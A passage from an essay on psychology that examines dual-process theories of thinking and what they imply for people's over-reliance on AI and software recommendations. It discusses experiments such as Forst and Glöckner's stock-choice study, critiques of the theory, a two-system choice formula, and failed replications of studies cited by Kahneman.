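|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 94% | Good | Good |
| Expert 2 | 79% | Bad | Good |
| Expert 3 | 73% | Good | Bad |
| Expert 4 | 63% | Good | Bad |

A person could follow the most reliable expert who favours one stock over the other, which is expert 2, and pick B. Or she could count the favourable predictions for each stock and pick A by three to two. Or she could weight each expert by how far his record exceeds the 50% he would get by guessing. Experts 3 and 4 then contribute 23 + 13 = 36 points to A, while expert 2 contributes 29 to B, so she picks A. People associate step-by-step methods like these with deliberation.

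Forst and Glöckner's own model has no such steps. It is a network in which each expert and each stock has a level of activation. Experts raise the level of the stocks they favour and lower the level of the others, and the two stocks suppress each other. Influence also runs backwards, so an expert who agrees with the leading stock gains weight. All the levels change together, round after round. When the input to a stock is positive, its level becomes

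new level = 0.9 × old level + input × (1 − old level)

A stock at 0.5 that receives an input of 0.1 stays at 0.5, and one that receives 0.2 rises to 0.55. When the levels stop changing, the person chooses the stock with the higher level. The number of rounds predicts how long she will take, and the gap between the levels predicts how confident she will be.

One adjustable number, *P*, allows for differences between people. An expert who is right with probability *v* starts with a weight of (*v* − 0.5)^*P*. If *P* is 1, an expert who is right 80% of the time has three times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. If *P* is 2, the ratio is nine.

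Forst and Glöckner told about half the participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the others to make conscious, reflective decisions and take their time. They then worked out which method best matched each person's choices, decision times and confidence.

| | Told to be intuitive | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
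| Chose the stock that the experts' records favoured | 87% | 91% |
| Best described by the network | 63% | 54% |
| Best described by weighted adding | 24% | 33% |
| Best described by a simpler rule | 13% | 13% |

People who deliberated were slower and a little more accurate, but the mix of methods did not differ significantly between the groups. The network also predicted the deliberating group's choices, times and confidence better than the intuitive group's. We would expect the opposite if deliberation had switched people to step-by-step rules. The decision times are especially informative because every problem had four experts, so someone adding up weights should take about as long on each. Instead, people were faster when one stock was clearly better, as the network predicts.

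This is good evidence that telling people to deliberate does not necessarily change how they think, but weaker evidence against the existence of two types of thinking. The share of people who seemed to be adding up weights rose from 24% to 33%, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest shift reliably. System 2 is defined by its use of working memory, but participants had little to hold there because all the information stayed on the screen. Forst and Glöckner warn against concluding that intuition and deliberation are the same process, since tasks that require more effortful steps might use a different one.

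The experiment also resembles taking advice, because participants had to weigh sources that were sometimes wrong. If its results carry over, doctors whose hospital tells them to "think carefully" about software recommendations may take longer and make slightly better decisions, but weigh the evidence much as they did before.

### Could any result refute the theory?

Sherman and Klein complain that dual-process theorists can explain away almost any result. They criticise De Neys's model, in which System 1 can produce both the wrong answer and the right one, and people deliberate when the two conflict. The model requires System 1 to detect the conflict, but a lot of behavioural and brain-imaging evidence suggests that detecting conflict takes attention and effort, as System 2 processes do. De Neys could reply that what looks like System 2 is a skill that people have practised until it became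 automatic. Sherman and Klein argue that if this reply is always available, no observation could count against the model.

They also dispute that System 1 normally goes first. In Keith Payne's research on stereotypes, people glimpse an object, have to say whether it is a gun or a tool, and rely on a racial stereotype only when they cannot tell. Deliberate judgment has priority, and people use intuition when that judgment fails. Similarly, a radiologist might rely on a suggested grade only when she cannot make out the image herself. Her over-reliance would then begin with a failed attempt to judge, which reverses the order that default-interventionists assume.

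The best defence is that "dual-process theory" names a family of theories, and experiments can refute, and have refuted, individual members of it. For example, many theorists assumed that people who solve tricky problems usually start with the wrong answer and correct it, but Bago and De Neys found that most solvers had been right from the start. However, theorists responded by keeping the two systems and changing what System 1 could do, which is the habit Sherman and Klein object to.

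Researchers who study machine advice can fall into the same habit, for example by assuming that a deadline had no effect because people were not deliberating anyway. To test that explanation, they would have to predict before the study how many people would deliberate without a deadline, and measure that number separately.

Sherman and Klein recommend dropping the two categories and measuring each process separately. In their research on bias, they estimate an automatic reaction, an intended response, and a third process that decides between the first two when they conflict. They then test what interferes with each process. Short deadlines, for example, weaken both the intended response and the process that decides. A study of software advice could likewise separately estimate how often people notice that a recommendation is wrong and how often those who notice reject it.

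De Neys himself has lost interest in how many processes there are. In a 2021 article, *On dual- and single-process models of thinking*, he argued that decades of debate had produced no evidence that could decide between one process and two. If mental load lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on hard problems and 2 on easy ones, a two-process theorist would conclude that the hard problems need System 2, while a one-process theorist would conclude that they need more of the same process. Brain scans don't settle the question either, because greater activity in a region could reflect a second process or more of the first.

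He added that the answer would not matter much, because even if psychologists knew for certain that there were two processes, they would still have to find out what makes people start thinking about a problem, what they do while they think, and what makes them stop. This seems right for over-reliance, except that the labels affect which experiments people run. A researcher who believes that people switch between two systems will look for ways to trigger System 2, and may overlook a user who is already thinking but lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake.

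### A formula with two systems in it

One way to make a flexible theory testable is to write it as an equation. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, did this for choices between products. In their model, System 2 controls a decision with probability α and always picks the option that is best for the person. Otherwise System 1 picks at random, but favours options that are familiar or eye-catching. The chance that someone chooses option *x* is

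(1 − α) × *w*(*x*) / (sum of all *w*) + α if *x* is the best option

where *w* is an option's pull on intuition. Suppose a shopper deliberates 40% of the time, so α is 0.4. Laptop A suits her best and has a pull of 1, while laptop B is in all the advertisements and has a pull of 3. The shop then adds laptop C, with a pull of 1.

| | A | B | C | A's sales ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laptops | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 55% | 0.6 × 3/4 = 45% | – | 1.22 |
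| Three laptops | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/5 = 52% | 0.6 × 3/5 = 36% | 0.6 × 1/5 = 12% | 1.44 |

If System 1 made every choice, C would take a fifth of A's sales and a fifth of B's, so B would outsell A by three to one with or without C. With System 2 in the formula, B still loses a fifth but A loses only about a twentieth, because shoppers who are deliberating never choose C. A's share also never falls below 40%, however many inferior laptops the shop adds. Sales figures could contradict either prediction, so this version of dual-process theory is refutable. Masatlioglu and Vu applied the model to existing data on choices between earlier and later rewards, and it outperformed several standard models.

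Even a good fit would not show that people have two systems. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same equation describes someone who remembers which option is best 40% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. It also describes someone who follows an outside recommendation 40% of the time. That is a particular problem for research on AI advice, because α could be the rate at which a person thinks for herself or the rate at which she copies the machine. In its basic form, the equation also makes System 2 infallible, which Evans and Stanovich call a fallacy.

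### What a wrong answer reveals about thinking

Studies of AI users rarely use an equation. Many record whether people accepted wrong advice and infer from this whether they were thinking. Evans criticised that inference in 2012, in a passage quoted in the essay on working memory. Whether an answer is correct depends on a standard from outside psychology, such as logic or probability, so correctness cannot define the process that produced the answer. For instance, a sports fan who has watched hundreds of matches can predict results well without reflecting.

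Stupple and Ball (2023), in *Explaining normative–deliberative gaps is essential to dual-process theorizing*, list other reasons why a person who deliberates may still give an answer that the experimenter marks wrong. The person may have understood the task differently, preferred another strategy, lacked the necessary ability or knowledge, or been working to a standard of correctness that experts dispute. For example, a doctor who accepts an AI's treatment plan that the experimenter considers wrong may have decided that the patient would not tolerate the plan considered correct.

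A simple calculation shows how little the acceptance rate reveals. Let *d* be the share of users who deliberate. Suppose that people who do not deliberate accept wrong advice 90% of the time, and that those who do accept it at a rate of *q*. Then

acceptance of wrong advice = (1 − *d*) × 90% + *d* × *q*

Two very different groups of users can produce the same result:

| | Share who deliberate | Deliberators who accept anyway | Overall acceptance | If everyone deliberated |
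|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 33% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Group 2 | 80% | 65% | 70% | 65% |

Most people in the first group are not thinking, so an interface that made them think could cut over-reliance by more than half. The same interface would achieve almost nothing in the second group, where most people are already thinking and getting it wrong. They need better information or an easier way to check. If a study reports only the 70%, readers cannot tell which group it describes.

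It is just as unsafe to infer that a user reasoned carefully because she rejected wrong advice. She may dislike computers and reject all their advice, or she may be an expert who saw the mistake at a glance.

Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014) distinguish research on which inputs lead to which behaviour from research on the mechanism that links them. Most studies of AI advice examine only inputs and behaviour. They can show that an interface reduces over-reliance without showing how, and designers may not need to know how. But researchers go beyond this evidence when they report a change in behaviour as a change in thinking.

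### The studies in Kahneman's book

Some people doubt the two systems because *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relies in places on experiments that have not held up, such as the disfluent-font study. The worst affected chapter, where Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option", is about priming, in which a word or image is supposed to influence behaviour without the person noticing.

One of its main examples was a 1996 study by John Bargh, who later became a critic of dual-process theory, and two colleagues. Students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a second experiment, the words slowed people down only when the experimenters expected them to.

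In 2017 the blog Replication Index published a critical analysis of the chapter's evidence. Kahneman replied in a comment that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to give dependable results. He accepted that the evidence was much weaker than he had believed and that the effects could not be as large as he had suggested. He still thought that priming could influence behaviour. He noted the irony that his first article with Tversky was about researchers who put too much trust in small samples.

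The book's account of mental fatigue matters more here than priming, which has little to do with whether people check a machine's answer. Kahneman described research on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control and deliberate thought draw on a limited supply of energy, and that people who use it up fall back on intuition. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested this on more than 2,000 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

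Kahneman also cited a study of Israeli parole judges, who granted about 65% of requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. He suggested that tired, hungry judges fell back on the easy default of refusing. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last before a break. Staff may accept more wrong advice late in a shift, but these studies are not reliable evidence that they do.

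Anchoring and the bat-and-ball error, which the book also covers, replicate well. The distinction that Evans and Stanovich defend rests on evidence other than priming and ego depletion.

### If thinking comes in degrees

Over-reliance would still happen if the critics were right and people had one process, which they could run for longer or with more care. Forst and Glöckner mention a family of models in which a person gathers evidence until one side is far enough ahead. For example, a clerk might decide whether to pay a claim once one side leads by 4 points. Each fact she reads is worth 1 point and is equally likely to favour either side. If the software recommends payment, that side starts 2 points ahead, and she pays 75% of the time. If she is more careful and waits for a lead of 10 points, she pays only 60% of the time with the same head start.

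A user could be less swayed by an automated recommendation the more careful she is, without ever switching between System 1 and System 2. In dual-process terms, we would say she overrode the machine more often.

On the one-process view, each increase in care should reduce over-reliance a little. If deliberation instead has to start before it can help, over-reliance should drop suddenly when it starts. But people might start deliberating at different points, and averaging over them would turn many sudden drops into a smooth curve. A researcher would need many decisions from each person to see the difference, and even then a one-process model with a threshold might produce the same drop.

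Researchers could still gain something from treating thinking as a matter of degree. They would measure how much of the evidence a user looked at, how much weight she gave it, and when she stopped, rather than ask whether she deliberated. Rastogi and colleagues' formula already works this way, with separate weights for the facts and the AI. Researchers would then say that a user stopped early, not that she never started deliberating, and would ask whether stopping there was a mistake.

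Most of the practical advice does not depend on whether there are two systems, because researchers tested it by changing the interface or the training and observing what people did. People catch more errors when a mistake is easy to see, as when an AI's route goes through the wall of a maze. Trainee teachers were better at resisting misleading recommendations when they answered first, whether because this made them deliberate or because it gave them their own answer to compare. Telling users how often a system is wrong also remains sensible, since both careful and careless users need to know.

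Advice is much less secure when it depends on identifying which system someone is using. A hospital might count it as a lapse whenever a doctor accepts a recommendation in under five seconds. This rule would flag an expert who recognised a correct answer immediately, and miss a junior doctor who spent two minutes finding reasons to agree with a wrong one.
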